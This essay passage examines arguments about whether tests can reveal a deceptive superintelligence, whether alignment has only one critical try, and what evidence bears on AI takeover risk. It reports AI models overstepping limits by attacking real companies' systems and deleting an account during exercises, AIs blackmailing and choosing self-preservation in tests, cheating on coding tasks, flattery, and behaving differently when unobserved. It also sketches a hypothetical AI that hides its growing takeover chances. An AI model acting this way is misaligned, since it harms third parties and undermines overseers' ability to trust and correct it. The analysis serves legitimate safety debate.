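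The problem with this argument is its second step. If people really had no idea how a superintelligence would reason, they could not predict that it would resist being switched off, gather resources or wait for a good time to act. Bostrom's case for danger depends on those predictions, just as the arguments for God depend on claims about what God would do. He could say instead that people can predict a superintelligence's broad aims but not its methods, as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without knowing how. This keeps the case for danger, but it no longer implies that people know nothing about which AIs are dangerous. They could still reasonably judge, for example, that a chess program is not plotting against them.

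Danaher did not choose between the two arguments, but he thought they showed that the debate's standard of possibility was "absurdly low". Under that standard, an outlandish scenario could gain great practical importance merely because nobody could rule it out for such a powerful being. He suggested in a note that a 5% or 10% risk of catastrophe might be enough to act on, but he denied that an infinitesimal risk was. "It might be deceiving us" is true at either level of risk, so that statement alone does not give a reason to act.

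Few people have answered him in print. The University of Galway's entry for *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* lists 14 citations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who largely shares Bostrom's concerns, discussed the paper in a 2015 blog post, *A disturbing parallel between AI futurology and religion*. At first he thought the comparison unfair, because sceptical theists believe that people already cannot judge what they see, whereas Bostrom was describing a predicament that might arise in the future. He dropped that objection when he reached the passage about Watson and the self-driving car, since a hidden superintelligence would put people in the predicament now. Häggström called the parallel highly worrying and admitted that he did not know what to make of it. Two years later he was still asking what evidence there was that no such AI existed.

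### What a run of passes can show

Danaher's two arguments leave out the possibility that tests give some information but not enough. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

A laboratory has 2,000 AI systems, of which 10% are hostile. Half of the hostile ones are skilled deceivers that pass each test 99% of the time, as safe systems do. The other half are clumsy and pass only 50% of the time. Each system's chance of passing is the same on every test, regardless of its earlier results. The table shows how many systems of each kind would be left, on average, if the laboratory discarded every system that failed a test.

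| Tests passed in a row | Safe | Skilled and hostile | Clumsy and hostile | Chance that a remaining system is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,782 | 99 | 50 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1,764 | 98 | 25 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 1,712 | 95 | 3 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1,628 | 90 | fewer than 1 | 5.3% |

The first five tests are worth running because they catch nearly all the clumsy systems and cut the chance that a remaining system is hostile almost in half. The next five barely lower that chance, and a thousand more would not bring it below about 5.3%.

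The reason is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. A clumsy system is about half as likely to pass as a safe one (0.50 ÷ 0.99), so each pass roughly halves the odds that a system is clumsy rather than safe. A skilled system is exactly as likely to pass as a safe one, so the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that a system is skilled rather than safe.

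If h is the share of systems that are hostile and s is the share of hostile systems that are skilled, repeated passes bring the chance of hostility down towards this floor:

floor = hs ÷ (1 − h + hs)

With h at 10% and s at 50%, the floor is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. If only a tenth of the hostile systems are skilled, it falls to 1.1%. If all of them are, it stays at the laboratory's original 10%, and the tests were useless. To say that a skilled deceiver is *possible* is to say only that s is above zero. The floor could then be 5% or one in a billion, so Danaher was right to ask for more than possibility.

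The floor also depends on skilled hostile systems passing exactly as often as safe ones. If they passed 98% of the time instead of 99%, five tests would barely reveal the difference, but a system that passed 100 in a row would have only about a 2% chance of being hostile. The longer run helps only if each test gives the deceiver a separate chance to fail. If it recognises the test set, perhaps because the tests are all on the internet, 100 passes may be little more evidence of safety than one.

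Kovarik, Petersen and colleagues make the same point with a coding assistant that may be planting security flaws on purpose. They start with even odds that it is hostile and suppose that a hostile assistant would misbehave 1% of the time, whether or not anyone was testing it. After it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is hostile are below 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real work, the 1,000 passes are no evidence of whether it will plant flaws later.

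They also consider a hostile assistant that cannot tell tests from real tasks and so must choose one rate of misbehaviour for both. If it gains only by planting flaws after release, its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and would plant about ten flaws in the 10,000 real tasks that follow. Realistic tests would therefore catch most such assistants and make the rest behave well most of the time. This assumes that the testers notice every flaw, but they might miss sabotage disguised as an honest mistake.

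Other kinds of evidence can lower the floor by changing the estimate of how common skilled deceivers are, but more tests of the same kind will not. A skilled deceiver needs a goal that conflicts with its makers' goals, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan. Researchers can look for each of these separately. They can also study how training produces goals, or look inside a system for signs of planning that do not appear in its behaviour.

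People have already changed their estimates for reasons like these. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a chance of about 25% that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be plotting against their makers, and asked what evidence should change that figure. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) reports that its writer's estimate of the chance of scheming fell from about 25% to 15% for the first AIs that can speed up safety research tenfold. One reason it gives is that the Chinese model DeepSeek r1 can reason at length and knows a great deal about how AIs are trained, yet the notes it wrote while solving problems in ordinary training contained no plotting. The writer suggests that the model learned its habits of thought mostly from human text, in which people working hard on maths problems rarely scheme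 against whoever set them.

This evidence depends on the assumption that such a model cannot plan much without writing its plans down. The writer thinks the assumption holds for current models but says the argument is little evidence about AIs vastly more capable than people. One commenter replied that another model's notes were full of guesses about how its trainers would score it. The writer answered that those notes came from exercises whose instructions hinted at misbehaviour. Both could read the evidence they disagreed about, unlike the people arguing over whether Watson was secretly a genius.

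### Counting every result as confirmation

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took either a bad life or a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, because they said witches try to seem virtuous. Once she was in prison, they thought she was guilty whether she was afraid or calm.

Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), used Spee's account to introduce a rule of probability. Before seeing a piece of evidence, a person's confidence in a hypothesis must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. For a hypothesis H and a test that a system either passes or fails, this means:

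P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail)

The laboratory's first test illustrates the rule. Of the 2,000 systems, 1,931 pass, and 149 of those (7.7%) are hostile. The other 69 fail, and 51 of those (74%) are hostile. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two percentages average exactly 10%, the laboratory's starting figure. If a failure would raise suspicion, a pass must lower it, because otherwise the average would be higher than the starting figure.

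A failure raises the chance of hostility by 64 percentage points and a pass lowers it by only 2.3, because failures are rare and passes are common. A defender of Bostrom can therefore treat one failed test as alarming and one passed test as only slightly reassuring without contradiction, but cannot count failures as evidence while giving passes no weight. Repeated passes keep lowering the chance of hostility until it reaches the floor. By Yudkowsky's own rule, if he and Soares count cases of chatbots misbehaving as support for their theory, then good behaviour in similar situations must count against it, if only slightly.

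People break the rule most easily when the evidence is likely under their hypothesis. A hostile AI biding its time would probably pass the test, so a pass can feel like a successful prediction. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), an observation that is likely under one hypothesis can still make that hypothesis less likely, if the observation is even more likely under a rival. His example is a California official who in 1942 called the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans ominous.

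In the laboratory, five passes raise the chance that a system is a skilled deceiver from 5% to slightly under 5.3%, because they rule out most of the clumsy ones. About 97% of the remaining hostile systems are skilled, compared with half at the start, so the passes do support the claim that if this system is hostile, it is probably good at hiding it. But they also raise the chance that the system is safe from 90% to 94.6%, and people who look only at the figures for skilled deceivers can become more frightened as the evidence of safety grows.

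A perfect record can be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that unanimous evidence can make a claim *less* likely if the whole process of gathering it may be faulty. Suppose that the skilled deceivers in the laboratory never fail a test, while safe systems make an honest mistake on one test in a hundred. A system that passes 100 tests in a row then has a 13% chance of being hostile, which is higher than before the testing began. This does not break the rule, because a mistake now counts as evidence of safety. Once ten passes have weeded out the clumsy systems, a system that fails the eleventh test is almost certainly safe, since a skilled deceiver would have passed.

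### The colleague with the cookies

Barnett and colleagues think that suspicion of today's AIs would justify suspicion of everyone. They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who dismiss an AI's claims to be friendly because its developers kept training it until it made such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares add that many goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and that most of them would end badly if the AI pursued them hard enough. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies may be a kindness or a plot to poison everyone, and someone could even say that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a plot is implausible without specific evidence, whether the suspect is a coworker or an AI.

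The example works well against the argument from counting goals. A person could list a thousand reasons for poisoning an office and only three for being generous, but the cookies would still almost certainly be safe, because the reasons are not equally common. A list of the goals an AI could have is no better a guide to the goal it does have. Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument that training tends to produce dangerous goals.

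The example works less well against the argument about training. The colleague probably brought the cookies by choice, so her kindness is some evidence of what she is like. Developers, however, reward a chatbot for friendly answers until it gives them reliably. If this training would produce friendly answers whatever the chatbot's goals were, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answers are almost no evidence about those goals. The probability that the chatbot is hostile then stays about where it was before it answered, whether that was high or low.

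Rewarding good behaviour can produce something that behaves well only under test. Kovarik, Petersen and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to prevent fast copying, so they checked the organisms' copying rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time, without intending to deceive anyone. Training can also produce a system that is friendly all the time, and the experiment does not show which outcome is more common in AIs.

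People also know far more about colleagues than about AIs. They have eaten food from other people all their lives and know that poisoning is extremely rare, and they understand human motives partly because they have them. Barnett and colleagues could point out that evidence about AIs is building up too. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations the AIs' training never covered, and rarely catch one plotting to kill anybody. That is good evidence against AIs that plot clumsily, because users would have caught them by now.

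Good behaviour so far is much weaker evidence against patient adversaries. A colleague who wanted to poison the office could do it today, so every harmless batch of cookies counts in her favour. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to Barnett and colleagues, argues that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so one that destroyed humanity now would gain nothing. A hostile AI that understood this would behave well for now. This inability is also a reason not to fear a takeover by today's models, whatever their goals.

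If someone did suspect the cookies, a laboratory test could reliably show whether they were poisoned. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to examine an AI's goals.

A closer comparison would be a colleague whose training corrected her every time she was unkind, and who could gain from poisoning people only after she took over the company. Her cookies would still be safe to eat, but years of harmless baking would be a poor reason to put her in charge. Her employers would have to rely instead on what they know about people in general, and they lack that kind of knowledge about AIs.

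## Whether there is only one try, and what can be predicted before it

Employers who choose the wrong manager can usually dismiss that person and choose better next time. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, argue in their 2025 book that there may be no next time with a superintelligence. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out their reasons. It concerns alignment, which means giving an AI goals that people can safely live with. The argument has roughly six steps:

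1. Before some point, AIs are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing their goals, so people can survive a failure.
2. After that point, an AI or a group of AIs could kill everyone if it preferred to, so a failure is final.
3. People can therefore try out alignment methods, and learn from the ones that fail, only before that point.
4. Conditions afterwards will differ from those of any test, because the AI will really have the option of taking over.
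5. Methods often fail the first time people use them in very different conditions, unless those people understand the system extremely well. Nobody understands AIs that well.
6. An attempt to align a superintelligence with today's knowledge will therefore probably fail, and nobody will be able to try again.

People who expect AIs to become able to take over can hardly deny that a failed test with such an AI would be disastrous. The main dispute is about how much conditions will change once AIs have that ability, and how much less effective existing methods will be as a result.

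Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with Bob, a co-worker whom somebody wants to make dictator of the country. Making him the pretend dictator of a town first would be a poor test of his character, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so he would have good reason to behave.

Engineers might try to fool a weak AI into thinking that it could take over, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI stupid enough to be fooled, and that believing in a fake weapon is different from building a real one and understanding it in detail. Engineers might also learn to read an AI's mind and predict what it would do with a real chance of power. But that prediction would rely on a theory of how AI minds work and change as they become more intelligent, and the first full test of that theory would come when an AI had a real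 chance of power.

Yudkowsky and Soares have often heard the complaint that their argument is unscientific, and they refer critics to the designers of space probes, who cannot fully test a probe in the conditions it will meet. These engineers sometimes succeed the first time because they have robust tools and strong theories, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack. To show that even a strong theory can fail, they imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have had a great deal of evidence that they were ready. But those laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

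The story shows that a long run of successful tests can mislead people about new conditions, but not how often this happens. Newton worked out his laws from falling objects and the movements of planets, and they were accurate enough to land a spacecraft on the Moon.

### Gradual progress

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of an AI company called Mechanize, doubt that AIs will cross a sharp line from helpless to all-powerful. They argue that there will be a long stretch in between, when people can make AIs safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing one version after another and fixing what went wrong. They place Microsoft in that stretch today, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily conquer the world. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make their descendants more intelligent, until the enhanced humans could defeat everyone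 else. That would take many generations, and people could correct mistakes along the way.

Their evidence is the history of OpenAI's language models. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, the models became far more controllable and more likely to follow instructions. OpenAI released models, found problems and patched them, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, makes a similar case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He adds that people will have AIs too, so their defences should improve as the danger grows. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a jump in intelligence like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Without such a jump, he thinks, people could keep using each generation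 of AIs to help make the next one safe.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barak's post that gradual progress does not remove the difference between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". On a gently sloping beach, a person who can't swim will still reach water that is too deep. The gentle slope helps only if that person can tell how deep the water is getting.

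Another participant showed how an AI could hide the danger it poses. Suppose its chance of succeeding in a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it thinks the chance has reached 23%. Its power grows smoothly, but its makers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it will try on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If it fails, they will have caught a hostile AI that they can study.

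Barak answered that there will be many copies of many companies' AIs, so people would probably detect some of the attempts. How useful that is depends on how early the AIs try. If three AIs try when their chances of success are 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, the risk that at least one succeeds is about 1.6%, which is a small risk to take for three warnings. If four AIs wait until their chances are 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the risk is about 42%.

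"Only one try" is also slightly misleading, because success does not end the danger. As one commenter put it, people can lose only once in a repeated game. After aligning one superintelligence, they would have to align each more capable successor. With a 95% chance of success each time, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 60%. The odds could be better, since an aligned superintelligence might help people align the next one.

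Gradual progress can also be fast. Genetic engineering would give people decades between generations, while AI companies release new models every few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous but thinks it will be too fast for a series of failed takeovers to come first. S.K. uses the same scenario against Barnett and colleagues. In it, a company improves its AIs step by step, and nobody notices that one of them has dangerous goals because nobody can read its reasoning. Such a scenario shows that step-by-step development could end in disaster, but not that it is likely to.

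### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that Yudkowsky often confuses two claims. The first is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and the second is that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a good chance that AIs will permanently take control from humanity. He accepts the first claim but expects people to learn a great deal before the critical try.

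A surgeon's first operation has to go well for the patient, but the surgeon has already practised on dead bodies and watched other people operate. This preparation is useful even though it differs from the operation itself. Christiano's equivalents include small models in which researchers can deliberately produce alignment failures, and standards for understanding an AI's inner workings that researchers cannot yet meet. He also thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its makers.

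He doubts that an AI would conceal its abilities for long. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training would work against one that held back. People should therefore see AIs do something slightly less impressive before any AI could design a terrible weapon. This argument is stronger for hidden abilities than for hidden goals, because an AI could do brilliant work for its developers while hiding its goals.

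Christiano worries that nothing will force AI companies to use what they could learn. If a bridge builder ignores engineering, the bridge soon collapses, but an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not clearly hold the extreme view that Christiano rejects. In their supplement, they say that people cannot *thoroughly* test their methods in the conditions that matter, but can do some testing and observation. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post called the extreme view a strawman. If it is, the disagreement is about how well lessons from this testing will carry over to the conditions that matter, and general arguments cannot settle that. As an example of something that does carry over, another participant pointed out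 that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Barak thinks Bob's case is misleading for a similar reason. He argues that there will be many Bobs, who will start as interns, become managers, and then perhaps run a real town and a real province. To reach the top undetected, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks people are much more likely to see repeated and increasingly large failures. He accepts that people might explain those failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

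Greenblatt, who also took part, agreed that researchers will probably be able to study AIs that hide their intentions, but described how this research could go wrong. Suppose AIs can hide reliably once they reach one level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers would then catch only AIs below the lower level, and would have to hope that what they learned also applied to more capable ones. AIs that are bad at hiding may also differ from AIs that are good at it, just as prisoners may differ from criminals the police never caught. Kokotajlo made the related point that tests find some faults and miss others, so each generation of AIs may look better aligned than the last while the faults that the tests miss get worse.

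### Predicting the end without the path

Barnett and colleagues want predictions about the AIs that come before a hostile superintelligence, though they do not ask to see the superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky has answered this kind of demand by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Critics and defenders of that answer offered examples in an online debate in 2024, and the table lists four of them.

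| Example | What people can predict | What they need to know | What else they can predict on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and weather | The average temperature in 2100, but not the weather in two months | How the climate works, and how much carbon people will emit | Average temperatures in 2040 and 2070 |
| A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute | That it will have decayed within an hour, but not when | The half-life, measured on other atoms of the same kind | That about half of any large sample will decay in the first minute |
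| A chess engine playing a person | That the engine will win, but not which moves it will make | The rules, that both sides want to win, and how strong each is | That it will also beat weaker players |
| An asteroid heading for Earth | Where and when it will hit | Its position and speed, and the law of gravity | Where it will appear in the sky each night |

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is the clearest case of an endpoint that is easier to predict than the path. After one minute the chance that it has decayed is 50%, so nobody can predict whether it will have. After an hour the chance that it has *not* decayed is less than one in a billion billion. But physicists are confident about the hour only because they have watched many other atoms decay, and nobody has watched other civilisations build superintelligences.

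The chess engine is a closer comparison because, like the superintelligence in dispute, it wins by planning better than its opponent. Critics questioned whether it fits, because chess has two players and one can win only if the other loses. People and AIs might not be opponents, or there might be many AIs with different goals. "Winning" might mean killing everyone or only becoming richer than everyone. Someone who has answered those questions can use the chess example to argue that a superintelligence would beat people who opposed it, but the example gives no reason to expect a contest.

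The climate and asteroid analogies support the critics more than the defenders. A climate scientist who predicted the temperature in 2100 but could say nothing about 2070 would seem suspicious, as would an astronomer who was sure of the impact but couldn't say where to point a telescope next month. The astronomer doesn't need to know the asteroid's colour, because the theory of its orbit doesn't depend on it. Similarly, people who predict an AI disaster don't need to know which company will lead the industry or when a superintelligence will arrive, but they should be able to say something about whatever they think will cause the disaster, such as how training shapes an AI's goals.

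Claims about what is possible need less support than predictions do. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that flight was possible, without predicting anything about the first aeroplanes. People can infer from human brains that great intelligence is possible, and perhaps that something smarter than a human is too. That justifies some caution, but a claim that disaster is more than 80% likely needs a theory of how it will happen.

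### Which predictions each side has made

Yudkowsky and Soares connect their theory to existing AIs. They say that training produces strange drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful, and they list six kinds of evidence. In tests, Anthropic's AI Claude blackmailed people, and AIs from several companies chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. The other four kinds are cheating on programming tasks, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, extreme flattery from ChatGPT, and chatbots that drove users towards delusion or suicide.

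Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and human-like. People also blackmail, cheat and flatter, they argue, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. S.K. answers that one version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals, an obsession few people have. But the list could be worrying even if Barnett and colleagues are right, because a person who became vastly more powerful than everyone else could also be a disaster, as a commenter on their essay pointed out.

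Another commenter there denied that the examples show any special foresight on Yudkowsky's part. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track went back and forth along one straight piece of it. AI researchers knew about this kind of unintended behaviour before Yudkowsky began writing about safe AI. This is a fair reason to give him less credit as a forecaster, but it does not weaken the evidence that training can go wrong.

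Yudkowsky's forecasting record has other weaknesses. Barnett and colleagues complain that he and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them friendly, and that they later described their theory as compatible with the new evidence. Christiano recalls that Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. These mistakes are reasons not to rely on his judgement alone, but they have little to do with whether an alignment method that works on a weak AI would work on a powerful one.

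People who expect the critical try to go well think that lessons from weak systems will carry over to powerful ones. GPT-5's good behaviour can neither confirm nor refute this, so it is fair to ask them what they expect to see before the critical try. Barak expects harmful failures to grow in size well before any extinction, and he does not believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a single 16-hour training run. Such a sudden failure would count against his view. Kokotajlo, by contrast, does not expect an AI to seize its company's data centre and get caught before another AI succeeds in taking over. If he did expect several such incidents, he would think that people had several chances to learn.

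Barak called the book's outlook "anti empirical" because no evidence from the before period seemed likely to change its authors' minds, and he asked what would. One participant in the discussion proposed that models should score close to zero on tests for failures such as lying, deleting users' code or encouraging psychosis. Alternatively, humans could completely understand GPT-2 Small, a tiny and long-outdated language model. The participant said that passing these tests would change their expectations but probably not their overall view. Someone else warned that developers might drive the measured failures to zero without fixing the cause.

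Yudkowsky anticipated part of this difficulty in a 2016 exchange about whether alignment problems would be hard. His correspondent suggested that they could at least agree it was an empirical question, but Yudkowsky was nervous about whether anyone could settle it before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems went wrong, he expected the other person to say that more capable ones would not, and he doubted that the world would last long enough to find out. Optimists can dismiss bad behaviour in weak AIs as immaturity, and pessimists can dismiss good behaviour as irrelevant, so either side can keep its view through almost any result unless it says in advance which results would matter.

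### Evidence from present systems

Nobody can yet test the claim that a superintelligence would defeat a given safeguard, but it relies on narrower claims that people can study now. These include the claims that training gives AIs goals their makers did not intend, that AIs behave differently when they think they are being tested, and that safeguards developed on weaker systems fail on stronger ones.

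Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on all three. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 records and later found the fourth. A wider scan of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

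#### Unintended goals

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and the model then entered a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish their task even when that could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together, or tried to hide what they had done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before and during its attacks, but the stop command did not work.

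These findings fit the view that training an AI to succeed can give it a drive to succeed that overrides limits its makers care about. They don't support the idea that these models secretly wanted something else. Someone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that the models were doing their assigned job, badly and dangerously, and that engineers can fix such faults. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an AI able to take over would not need a secret goal to do terrible damage, because pursuing a task with too little concern for whatever was in the way might be enough.

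#### Conduct in a test

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed other copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time and out of context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then reran the model many times from the point just before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish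 it instead.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. It took some action against the company's site in about 69% of reruns. Clearer signs that the site was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

An AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well in tests and badly outside them. Mythos 5, by contrast, did harm while insisting it was in a test. This is partly reassuring, since an AI that misbehaves when it thinks nothing is real is easier to catch, but it also makes test results hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after saying their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the simulation doesn't show how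 they would have acted on the real internet.

Mythos 5's answers also seemed to depend on its audience. It admitted in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question that it might be causing real harm, and in 27% when the question promised that its operators would not see the reply. Anthropic considers the effect small, but a difference like this would matter if a much more capable model had something to hide.

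#### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic had seen and described in print milder forms of the same faults in earlier models, but its checks before release did not indicate that anything this serious was likely. Nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. Small failures came before larger ones, much as Barak had predicted, but people saw the small failures and still did not prevent the larger ones, which is what pessimists fear.

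The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did improve. In a recreated exercise, each was willing to do something severely harmful about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. These figures fit Barnett and colleagues' account of steady repair well, especially since Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model Anthropic compared. A critic would note that 30% is still far from zero, and that Mythos 5 had been worse than some older models.

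The improvement also varied by situation. Anthropic reran three of the incidents with several models, starting just before a harmful step, and counted how often each model declined to continue. In the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 declined every time and Mythos 5 only about 23% of the time. In an incident involving an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Anthropic warns that such reruns are an unreliable guide, because each model was continuing another model's work for only one step. Still, anyone who had looked only at the Mythos 5 incident would have concluded that the problem was fixed in Opus 5.

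When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. When they gave the reminder three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. In tests on the incidents, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour, but a separate set of monitors that reviews models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

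People must understand what went wrong to learn from a failure, and here that took more than one attempt. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational mistakes by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September, after experiments on the same records, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It never found a single cause of the bias in Mythos 5's training, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias.

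Barnett and colleagues think that engineers normally make progress with fixes that work without a full explanation, and that OpenAI brought its own models under control this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can trust a method in conditions they have never tested only if they understand why it works.

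## Whether precaution requires a testable claim

Governments have to decide what to do about powerful AI before engineers agree on whether fixes that work on weak systems will work on strong ones. Defenders of worst-case claims argue that a government can have good reason to act on a claim that nobody has tested:

1. The harm would be irreversible, so nobody could wait to see it and then respond.
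2. No decisive test can come before it.
3. Whether to take a precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what the precaution costs and achieves. Whether the claim counts as science makes no difference.
4. A claim can therefore justify action before anyone has tested it.

The argument can work even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a measure costing 1 unit would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 1%, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 10 units, and the measure saves 5 of them. If the chance is only 0.1%, the measure saves half a unit, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is 0.2%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.3% should therefore pay for the measure, even though they are almost sure the disaster won't happen.

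Critics cannot defeat this argument just by pointing out that nobody can test the claim, but they can ask where the numbers came from.

### Where the numbers come from

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to check such estimates against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the passage where they give this reason.

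A defender can reply that the argument does not need an exact probability. Someone unsure whether the probability is 1% or 20% need not decide, because both are above the 0.2% threshold. But the calculation gives no answer to someone whose estimate ranges from 0.001% to 20%. If no observation could bear on the claim, nobody would have much reason to prefer one end of that range to the other. Evidence from present AIs narrows the range somewhat, but not enough to make people agree.

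The benefit of the measure is uncertain too. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 10%. Anyone who believes that a superintelligence would defeat every safeguard cannot assume that a safeguard would halve the risk. On that view, the only measures left are those that prevent or delay the construction of a superintelligence, and they cost much more. If such a measure cost 100 units and removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile only above a probability of 10%. The circumvention claim therefore supports stronger measures than its defenders would otherwise need, but justifying those measures also requires better evidence of danger.

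The second premise is weaker than it looks because partial evidence can come first, even though a decisive test cannot, and that evidence may be worth waiting for. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, the measure costs 20 units and halves the risk, and the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Acting now saves 5 units on average. If a year of free research would reveal the true chance, the government could wait and act only if it was 9%, saving 12.5 units on average. Waiting is then better unless there is more than a 60% chance that the measure will no longer work by the end of the year.

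The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts, describes this choice as an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk. To decide, a government needs to know how large the risk is, how quickly its options are disappearing, and whether it will learn anything from research while it waits.

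### Pascal's wager

In the original example, raising the loss from 1,000 units to a billion lowers the break-even probability from 0.2% to one in 500 million, a threshold that almost any frightening story could meet. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal took this reasoning to its limit by arguing that people should believe in God if there is any chance that God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice.

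The philosopher Neil Manson found the same reasoning in some arguments for protecting the environment. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he divided precautionary principles into three parts: the damage an activity might do, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. One version, which he called the catastrophe principle, requires people to know only that an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. They must then apply the remedy, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

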